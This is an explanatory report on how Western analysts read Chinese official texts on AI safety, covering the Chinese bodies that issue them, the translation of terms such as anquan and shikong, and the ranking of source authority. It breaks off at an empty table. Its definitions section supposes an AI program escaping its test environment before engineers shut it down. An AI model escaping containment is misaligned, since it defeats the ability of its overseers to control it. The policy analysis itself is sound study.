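# How Western Analysts Read China's Official Positions on AI Safety

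## Who speaks about AI safety in China, and who interprets it abroad

Chinese officials have issued plans, rules and speeches on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, and since 2021 some have dealt with the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. The texts come from the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, ministries and regulators, committees that write technical standards, and Party-run newspapers. Analysts abroad study them for clues to what China's rulers believe about AI and what they will do about it. Some analysts see growing worry about dangerous AI, while others see a government bent on policing speech, or a diplomatic campaign for influence over international rules.

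Analysts disagree partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and partly because statements about AI safety come from many speakers in China. A speech by the president, a voluntary standard and a newspaper editorial carry very different authority, and a foreign reader who attributes them all to "China" will misjudge some of them.

### Why the reading matters

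On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. President Donald Trump answered the next day that he did not want to give up America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A Microsoft executive quoted in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* had made the argument earlier, dismissing the idea that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had.

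The argument has three steps: if the United States slows down, Chinese developers will carry on; they will then catch up or pull ahead; and a Chinese lead would be worse for Americans than the risks of going fast. The first step is a claim about Chinese intentions, and official Chinese texts are a large part of the public evidence on it. Campaigners for an international agreement also depend on those texts, because they need it to be at least plausible that Chinese developers would slow down too.

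Amodei's concern depends less on China's intentions. He told CBS that competition with China is the "toughest dilemma" for any speed limit on AI development, because the military advantage at stake is so large that checks against cheating would have to be "ironclad" (reported by the Otago Daily Times in *'Very negative forces' raising concerns over AI*). If he is right, even a sincere Chinese promise would not be enough without such checks.

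*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume that their rival has dropped safety to win a reckless race. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to an article in The Wire China, there is also a commercial motive for portraying China this way, since American companies often cite the Chinese threat and a supposed Chinese indifference to risk when they lobby against regulation.

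### Four terms

*Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. Experts differ on how strictly to define it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a program escaped its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, the incident might meet the European definition but would not meet the report's. Chinese officials also use the phrase for modest failures. In May 2026, three agencies listed "operational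 loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change with every major release. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, American policy circles came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

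*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on how this process could end in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human abilities far behind. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the paper as an early sign of concern among China's leading scientists.

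### The speakers

After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan described the Chinese bureaucracy for American readers in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He warns that parts of his description are informed speculation, since outsiders can hardly see the rivalries inside the bureaucracy. His main point is that the Party holds power even where a state body signs the document. The Party directs ministries through reporting chains and through its own committees inside them, which is why analysts speak of the *party-state*.

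Xi, who is also the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo set the direction of AI policy and approve the large decisions, leaving the detailed requirements to others. They want AI to bring growth and national strength while staying controllable, and they fear falling further behind the United States. The Politburo also holds study sessions with invited experts. Its April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

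The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI used across the economy and issues the national plans to promote it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits its 2017 plan with mobilising ministries, research institutes and local governments. Leaders then thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not foresee generative models, so the plan is weak evidence of what they think about today's systems. The legislature could pass a general AI law but showed no sign of hurrying to do so in 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #21*). It did add a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that year (*AI Safety in China #23*).

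The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct control over AI companies. It has led the drafting of the binding rules on AI, and it runs a system of compulsory registration and testing before release. For most of the time it has regulated AI, Sheehan writes, its main aim was to keep the technology from undermining the Party's existing controls on online content; over the past two years or so it has also taken up cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes special enforcement campaigns against misuse. Since July 2026, any platform that hosts human-like chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users has had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief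 of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and wants to turn broad principles into tests that engineers can run. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence while holding off on new binding rules. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the third version came out on 14 September 2026.

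Three economic and scientific ministries also influence AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, wants AI to spread through industry and controls a good deal of funding. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across government, but nobody announced this, and Sheehan cannot establish how the arrangement works. The Ministry of Science and Technology wants scientific breakthroughs. It funds large projects and advises the leadership, but has had little part in domestic AI rules since a reorganisation in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants industrial applications. It co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies technical staff, many of them at its think tank CAICT. Ding reports in *ChinAI #351* that in 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a round of safety/security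 assessments.

The Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, wants to keep out foreign spies and hackers and to protect the regime. It helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities and has become surprisingly vocal in public. In March 2026 it issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the dangers of the AI agent OpenClaw, and the title drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on six principal risks of AI, including one to the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Chen also named American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

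China's Foreign Ministry wants global AI rules to be made through the United Nations, with China taking part. It works through diplomacy and publicity, and releases official English accounts of leaders' speeches, such as *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Its arms control department coordinates AI matters. DW reported that representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

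State media try to persuade readers of the Party's positions but cannot make rules. *People's Daily* is the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *China Daily* and *Global Times* publish in English for foreign readers.

Outside the government, state-backed laboratories want funding and scientific standing. Shanghai AI Lab is the most productive of them on safety. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI, so he can appear as a scientist in one text and as a standard-setter in another. University scholars want influence on policy and often have it, because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Several of them lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that its founders present abroad as China's AI safety institute. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba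 and Moonshot want better models and paying customers. They decide what to build, but in Sheehan's account their executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. That may be changing. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed AGI in public, according to Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies.

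### The readers abroad

Much of what English speakers know about these bodies comes from a small number of people who read Chinese. Carnegie is the most prominent of the think tanks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) began a series that analyzes China's first AI regulations term by term and traces each part to the academics, officials and journalists who shaped it. Carnegie's researchers also interview people in China. These interviews yield facts that no document contains, such as the NDRC's unannounced role, but other analysts cannot easily check them. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, keeps a dated record of policy and industry news in *Artificial Intelligence*.

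University projects work closer to the texts. DigiChina, at Stanford, publishes translations and asks specialists to comment on new documents. It asked five specialists to contribute to its *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, pointed out that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of these. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Chinese policy proposals from 2016 onwards to see which bodies receive which tasks.

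Readers who don't know Chinese depend on what translators choose to publish. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes the newsletter *ChinAI* and lets his subscribers vote on what he translates. *ChinAI #343* presents a long CAICT report on AI safety/security. The newsletter *Sinocism* published the July speech by Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, with Chinese and English side by side. The AI model Claude translated the speech, and *Sinocism* edited the translation. *ChinaTalk* offers interviews, and in its *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* one speaker judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

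The China Media Project, which monitors Chinese media and Party language, is more suspicious. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that dialogue on catastrophic risks is worthwhile, but objects that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

Advocacy groups read Chinese statements with a policy goal in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, collected quotations in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo is useful because it gives a source for each quotation. However, it does little to distinguish Xi's rank from that of individual professors, and it leaves out discouraging statements, as its title suggests. It also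 dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025 instead of February. June is when Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which the memo cites.

Concordia AI, which fits none of these types, is a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners in English, chiefly through its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and an annual report. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the 2026 report found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety grew by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia also tests models for dangerous abilities and hosts a safety forum at the state-backed World AI Conference. Because it takes part in the work it describes, it learns of developments early and has reason to stay on good terms with the authorities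 it covers.

### The main official texts, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Issued by | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | New Generation AI Development Plan | CMS |
| September 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Sheehan |
| 2021 | CAC and others | Regulation on recommendation algorithms | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2022 | CAC and others | Regulation on deepfakes | Carnegie Endowment |
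| 2023 | CAC and others | Regulation on generative AI | Carnegie Endowment |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping | Global AI Governance Initiative | Sheehan |
| November 2023 | China and other governments | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks | Sheehan |
| July 2024 | Party leadership | Decision of the Third Plenum | Sheehan |
| September 2024 | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | The Straits Times |
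| April 2025 | Politburo | Summary of a study session on AI | Concordia AI |
| July 2025 | Chinese government | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China Media Project |
| August 2025 | State Council | "AI+" plan for the use of AI across the economy | Sheehan |
| September 2025 | TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Sheehan |
| October 2025 | National legislature | Revised Cybersecurity Law, with a clause on AI | Concordia AI |
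| January 2026 | Politburo | Study session on future technologies | DigiChina |
| April 2026 | CAC, NDRC and the police ministry | Interim measures on human-like AI services | AI Under Heaven |
| May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and the industry ministry | Policy on AI agents | Outlook India |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Speech at the World AI Conference | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| July 2026 | CAC | Initiative on the global governance of AI agents | DigiChina |
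| 13 September 2026 | Minister of State Security | Essay on the risks of AI | The Straits Times |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | PTI |
| October 2026 | Chinese government | Export controls on AI | Concordia AI |

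## What the Chinese words for safety, security and control can mean

In 2025 Chinese standards bodies finished a set of national standards for chatbots and other generative AI services, covering how companies should filter training data and which questions a model should refuse. The China Media Project translated *anquan* in these standards as "safety" and cited them as evidence that the Chinese state puts political security first when it talks about safe AI. Concordia AI translated the same word as "security" and noted that the standards dealt with current harms and not frontier risks. Readers of the China Media Project will probably conclude that AI safety in China is largely censorship, while readers of Concordia will see the standards as separate from AI safety and can go on believing that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are much alike.

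### The senses of *anquan*

A single document can use the word for several kinds of danger. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), which CSET translated, is an early version of the main standard in the set. It requires developers to reduce errors in a model's answers (accident prevention), watch for injection attacks and data theft (cybersecurity), and remove material that incites people to subvert state power or harms the image of the state (content control). It also requires them to check that their supply of chips is stable, which is a national security concern given American export controls.

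A further sense is protection from AI that humans can no longer direct, which Chinese writers had in mind well before ChatGPT. A white paper by the industry ministry's think tank CAICT introduces public worries about AI with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which were meant to stop robots from harming people, and then mentions Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) calls these worries "security issues", a phrase that would lead an English reader to expect a discussion of hacking.

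In a note to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, the translators define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. This distinction suits malfunctions and cyberattacks but fits content control poorly, because a chatbot can criticise the Party without having malfunctioned or been attacked. CSET chose "safety" for the final version of the main standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), because it judged that the standard's authors were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, although their own English title uses "security". However, CSET's summary of the 2024 draft describes the draft's main purpose as keeping out content that the Party finds objectionable.

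The English draft also uses both "safety" and "security" where the Chinese has a single word. Its chapter on "Training Data Security Requirements" has sections on "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety", but the Chinese text uses *anquan* in all of these titles.

### *Kekong*, *zizhu kekong* and *shikong*

*Kekong* (可控) means controllable, and Chinese policy texts on AI have used it for years. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, warns that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot can count as controllable because it keeps to the Party line, or because it runs on Chinese chips and no foreign government can cut it off. A very capable AI system could meet either standard and still resist being corrected or switched off.

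The sense is much narrower in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). *Zizhu* means independent or self-directed, and the phrase refers to technology that does not depend on foreigners. Xi used it at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, when he called for home-grown AI chips and software. CSET's translation of the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), uses "autonomously controllable". Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* uses "self-controlled" but explains that Xi was essentially calling for independence from foreign suppliers. Without that explanation, either translation could suggest a machine that governs itself. Graham Webster, who edited DigiChina's forum on the session, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, prefers "independent" or "indigenous" and considers the meaning clear. Three paragraphs later in the summary, Xi uses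 *kekong* alone when discussing the risks of AI, so a search for "control" will find passages on two different subjects.

*Shikong* (失控) means "loss of control", but who is losing control, and of what, varies between uses. Arcesati thinks that Xi's use of it in his July 2026 speech probably referred to AI systems going wrong. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote another use from the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China Daily (2025) reported the concern that terrorists could get this knowledge from an AI model. In that case, the model would be doing what its user asked. The framework also discusses loss of human control over AI itself, so a count of the phrase would combine two different risks.

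State media can use these words even more loosely. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech, warns of AI technology going out of control (*shikong*) shortly after listing biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of data as dangers. In this context, the word may mean only harm that is no longer contained.

### Inherent risks and general intelligence

In July 2026, Xi also urged his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. The Chinese terms roughly mean risks that arise from within a technology and risks that derive from it. Arcesati reads the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, which would bring his views closer to those of Western safety researchers.

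The vocabulary is older than the speech, though. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) already had a chapter on "AI's inherent safety risks", and the next version added "derivative" risks to society at large, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The official translators of the speech wrote "secondary" instead of "derivative", so English readers can easily miss the connection and may think Xi considered these risks less important. Two days after the speech, Xinhua gave technological ethics, data security and regulation as its examples of inherent and derivative risks. That is some evidence against Arcesati's suggestion, although a news agency's examples do not settle what Xi had in mind.

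*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the term can also describe existing models that do many kinds of task. In a list for DigiChina of what the April 2025 summary left out, Helen Toner of CSET put "general-purpose AI" among recent developments and AGI among possible future ones. If Xi had used the Chinese term, his translators would have had to decide which of the two he meant. A call to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* may be a call for AGI or for a better all-round model, and the dispute over whether China is racing to build AGI depends partly on how the term is translated. Sometimes the next noun makes the meaning clear. Sheehan translated a phrase in a 2024 *People's Daily* article as "general-purpose large models" because large models were already on the market.

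### One phrase from 2018 to 2026

Chinese leaders have long used the formula 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*) when talking about AI. The middle word, *kekao*, means "reliable" and is fairly easy to interpret.

Xi used the formula at the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), he tells officials to prevent potential risks, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Someone who read only this version would probably conclude that Xi wanted AI that hostile powers could not sabotage or withhold. The formula comes right after the reference to national security, and earlier in the session Xi had said that China must hold the core technologies in its own hands. Sheehan similarly reads the leaders' early use of the formula as concerning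 national security and sovereign control, not whether the systems were technically safe.

Xi repeated the formula in April 2025. This time CSET translated it as "safety, reliability, and controllability", and the state-run magazine Beijing Review wrote "safe, reliable and controllable". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also used "safe" in DigiChina's forum. A reader of these versions would conclude that Xi wanted AI systems that do not malfunction or cause harm.

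The Chinese wording was the same in 2018 and 2025, but the English translations changed from "security" to "safety." Someone reading them in order might think the leader had changed his emphasis and that this was when Beijing came round to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Wagner and Zhou avoid this mistake by using "safe" for 2018 as well, but that makes the 2018 session look like an early call for AI safety, which Sheehan's reading does not support. Webster added a note to the forum giving both translations and admitting that the right English word varies with the context.

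The words around the formula are better evidence of a change. In 2018 Xi asked for potential risks to be analysed and prevented. In 2025 he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou add that the 2025 summary gives safety a whole paragraph, when such documents usually give it a sentence or two. An emergency response system also seems better suited to large accidents or attacks than to forbidden content. But Xi named no technology and described no scenario, so we can't tell from the paragraph whether he was thinking of runaway AI.

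Xi used the formula again in July 2026, as the Chinese wording reported in HK01's *習近平出席世界AI大會* (2026) confirms. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), translates it as "safe, secure and controllable", which no longer includes "reliable" and now gives both senses of *anquan*, safety and security.

| Occasion | Translator or publisher | English for 安全、可靠、可控 |
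|---|---|---|
| October 2018 study session | DigiChina | secure, reliable, and controllable |
| Leaders' remarks before 2021 | Sheehan | safe/secure, reliable and controllable |
| April 2025 study session | CSET, translating Xinhua | safety, reliability, and controllability |
| April 2025 study session | Beijing Review | safe, reliable and controllable |
| July 2026 speech | Official English text of Xi | safe, secure and controllable |

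### How analysts choose a sense

The quickest way to tell whether *anquan* means safety or security is to look at the words around it. *Guojia anquan* is national security and *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, and no competent translator confuses them. When *anquan* stands alone, the surrounding words may support different readings. Xi's 2018 sentence mentions both national security and the potential risks of AI development, so *anquan* can be read there as either security or safety.

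A term's position in a document can also help show what it means. When the Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in 2024, Sheehan noticed that the clause came in a list of threats to public safety, along with unsafe food and drugs, and that the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He therefore ruled out content control as the meaning. This method only works for long documents with clear divisions, and summaries of Politburo sessions have no such divisions. In the 2018 summary, the formula appears in the same paragraph as elder care, smart cities and policing.

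Analysts also consider who issued the text. A rule from the internet regulator is more likely to be about content than a statement from a committee of scientists is. But readers can infer very little about the intended meaning from TC260's name on a document, because TC260 is responsible for both the chatbot standard, with its long list of forbidden content, and a framework that covers political content and loss of human control.

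China's official English is an inconsistent guide to these words, even though it appears to come from the people who wrote the Chinese. In 2024 TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its framework and "security" in the English title of the draft standard. The official English version of the July 2026 speech renders *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable" and, a few paragraphs later, the longer formula as "safe, secure and controllable".

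Official English can also make safety more prominent than it is in the Chinese. In the Chinese text of that speech, Xi says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. In the English, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of equal weight. Similarly, CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name that the Carnegie Endowment prints beside it means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

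### Machine translation and the slash

CSET's translators explain their choice of English word in footnotes, while a machine translation normally gives one word without mentioning alternatives. In the Claude translation that *Sinocism* published, Xi asks how "safety" can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, and in the next paragraph he speaks of "common security". The official English version uses "security" in both places. Both versions are defensible, and *Sinocism*'s readers can check the translation against the Chinese.

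CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) opens with the words "ChatGPT said:", evidently left over from a chatbot's answer. It calls TC260's document the "AI Security Governance Framework", but TC260's English title uses "Safety", so a reader could reasonably think China had two frameworks.

Some translators write "safety/security" to preserve the ambiguity. Sheehan does so only where the sense is unclear and otherwise picks one word. Jeffrey Ding used the slash in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. It suits the report, which covers attacks on language models, false answers, large amounts of low-quality AI text and "value alignment lapses" (failures to keep a model's goals in line with human values). The slash leaves the reader to work out which sense applies, and it suggests that there are only two, although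 content control fits neither English word well.

### Whose control?

Several Chinese texts demand that AI remain "under human control", and English-speaking safety researchers say much the same. The phrase leaves open which humans should have control. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". On that view, concerns about human control and Party control overlap, since the Party could not control a system that nobody can shut down.

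An AI model can be under human control without being under the Party's, as when it faithfully helps a dissident organise a protest. A censored model might also obey the authorities in every test, yet its engineers might have no reliable way to stop it if it became much more capable. The second version of TC260's framework comes closest to addressing this engineering problem. It says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The proposal leaves open whether the company, the regulator or the user would use these controls.

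"Human control" can also mean more than the Party's authority or the ability to switch a system off. Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, which appears to extend the idea to preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. A society could lose control in this sense if people stopped making decisions for themselves, even with every machine working as designed.

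## How much weight a statement carries: ranking Chinese sources

Even a correct translation may not show whose view a sentence expresses. When US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton visited Beijing in 2012, the New York Times reported a "barrage of unusually harsh coverage" in official Chinese media. As 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* pointed out, the harsh words came from sources such as a *Global Times* editorial, while Vice Foreign Minister Cui Tiankai had spoken more softly. Cui may have had little power over policy, but he spoke for a ministry, whereas the editorial represented only a mass-market newspaper.

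### Where the ranking comes from

Alice Miller analysed China for the CIA from 1974 to 1990 and became a leading practitioner of the method that specialists use to rank Chinese sources. In *Valedictory* (2018), she traces it to the study of Nazi German and Soviet propaganda. Analysts who use it assume that the regime controls what the media publish and uses them as a tool of policy, so that its purposes can be inferred from the published text. Miller gives the example of the "four modernizations", which Chinese media always listed with agriculture first until February 1981, when they began consistently listing industry first. Nobody explained the change, but it was too consistent to be an accident.

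Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, applied this method of ranking sources to the warnings China gives before using force. Among leaders, the general secretary, president and premier outrank other Politburo members and vice premiers, who outrank ministers. In diplomacy, a statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks a Foreign Ministry statement, and an answer at a press briefing ranks lowest. In *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a "commentator article", and both express the views of the Party's Central Committee.

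Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, its statements rose through these ranks. Regional officials protested about border incidents in July 1978, and by late October the Foreign Ministry was protesting in its own name. *People's Daily* published its first authoritative commentary in September and a higher-ranking editorial in November. But a statement's high rank does not reliably predict action. In a dispute over Taiwan in 1999, Chinese warnings reached the highest levels of authority and sharpness, but China did not use force.

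Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment, used Miller's advice to sort sources into three groups. Authoritative sources explicitly speak for the regime, quasi-authoritative ones indirectly convey the view of an important organisation, and non-authoritative ones do neither. In *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012), Swaine studied China's reaction to the Obama administration's shift of attention to Asia and found only a handful of items in the first two groups and about a hundred in the third. The authoritative statements were restrained, and nearly all were answers at press conferences. A reader who counted articles without ranking them would have thought Beijing much angrier than its official statements suggested.

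The method went out of fashion as foreigners gained other ways to learn about China. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Wang (2025) argues that the method has become more useful under Xi because foreigners have lost access to archives and policymaking institutions. He focuses on *tifa* (提法), set phrases that leaders adopt and officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. He warns against drawing political conclusions from thin evidence, such as how often a word appears in one speech.

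### A ranking for texts on AI

Godwin and Miller studied crises, so their ranking leaves out regulations and technical standards, which matter a great deal for AI. The table below adds them. The order is approximate, especially for *People's Daily*, whose formal editorials belong near the top.

| Kind of text | Who approves it | Whom it addresses | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|---|
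| Central Committee decision | The Central Committee, at a full meeting | The whole Party and government | Broad goals that ministries must pursue |
| Politburo readout | The Party leadership, through Xinhua | Officials at every level | A direction for policy, usually without details |
| Leader's speech | The leader, normally within an agreed position | Depends on the occasion | A public position that officials will repeat |
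| State Council document | The cabinet | Ministries and provincial governments | Tasks and sometimes targets |
| Binding ministry rule | The ministries that issue it | Companies and other organisations | Duties that regulators can enforce |
| Non-binding standard or framework | A technical committee | Developers and testers | Nothing directly, though regulators may draw on it |
| Minister's signed essay | The minister | Officials and Party members | The ministry's priorities |
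| Foreign Ministry answer | The ministry | Foreign journalists and governments | A diplomatic position |
| *People's Daily* commentary | The newspaper or the office behind the byline | Party members and the public | No specific action |
| *Global Times* editorial | The newspaper's editors | The public, including foreigners | Nothing |
| Scholar's article or interview | The author, within the limits of censorship | Experts, officials or foreigners | Nothing |

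The ranking measures political authority, which is different from legal force. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring a Central Committee decision, but the CAC can enforce a rule that ranks well below it.

The State Council's "AI+" opinions show how it passes instructions down. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* gives the full text, which begins by addressing the provincial governments. Later opinions on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, say that they implement the "AI+" opinions. However, a State Council document need not concern catastrophic risk. The latest one in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official documents, dates from October 2026 and deals with employment.

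Godwin and Miller's ranking places signed essays by ministers two levels below statements by Xi, but such essays still carry authority, including the one on AI risks by Chen Yixin of the Ministry of State Security. In 2026, the Foreign Ministry and *Global Times* both responded to American calls for a slowdown, and the ministry's answers deserve more weight. Miller told Swaine that nothing in *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial newspaper and doesn't represent its parent, *People's Daily*.

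Scholars' articles are harder to rank. Miller asks whether they are published because they reflect the Party line or, like opinion pieces in American newspapers, carry no political weight until a leader takes up the idea. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, faced this problem with four translated texts: an article by a professor and a master's student, a white paper from the think tank CAICT, remarks by a vice minister and a readout of a State Council meeting. Arcesati uses the vice minister's remarks and the readout as evidence of the government's view, and attributes the article's pessimism about American dominance in AI to the professor and the student. Creemers also describes the texts separately, but then treats all four as a sketch of China's approach. His conclusion that China must catch up or face Western hegemony seems to rest mainly on the article. That conclusion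 may well be right, since Xi has often called for independence from foreign technology, but the article is weak evidence for it.

### Bylines that stand for offices

Some articles in *People's Daily* are signed with pen names based on the office that wrote them. According to China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022), "Zhong Zuwen" sounds like a short form of "article of the Organization Department", the body that manages Party appointments. "Guo Ping" stands for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (2017), so a commentary on AI under that name would be worth reading as the regulator's view.

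*Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (Tsai and Kao, 2013) found that Party units have teams of writers who publish under these pen names, which insiders can decode. The Diplomat traces the present system to 1991, when a small group at a Shanghai newspaper wrote as "Huangfu Ping" to support Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms. The system later spread because readers had grown tired of formal Party commentary, and it is still in use. *Pen Names and Power Plays, Behind a China-Korea Media Event* (Bandurski, 2025) counted eight commentaries in one month by "Zhong Caiwen", a pen name used jointly by the Party's propaganda department and its economic commission.

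Analysts disagree about how much authority such articles have. They made up Swaine's middle group, and his main example was "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that suggests "voice of the centre" and is used for articles on foreign affairs. After interviewing experts, Swaine (2016), in *Chinese Views on the South China Sea Arbitration Case*, dropped the middle group and judged Zhong Sheng not even partly authoritative. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party’s Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, concluded that the pen names they examined represent the views of the organ behind them.

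Both may be right, because the bylines represent different bodies. A small group at *People's Daily* probably writes the Zhong Sheng articles, and it does not make foreign policy. Zhong Zuwen stands for a department that runs the policy it writes about. Analysts can reasonably rank each byline by the office behind it and give it somewhat less weight than a text the office issues under its own name.

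### Sorting MIRI's quotations

MIRI describes its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* as a collection of statements from the Chinese government and "prominent figures" that show a desire to coordinate on AI. The memo does not claim that the professors it includes speak for the state. The 13 October 2026 version has 13 items. Some combine several statements, but the table counts each item once, under its main speaker or issuer.

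| Rank | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
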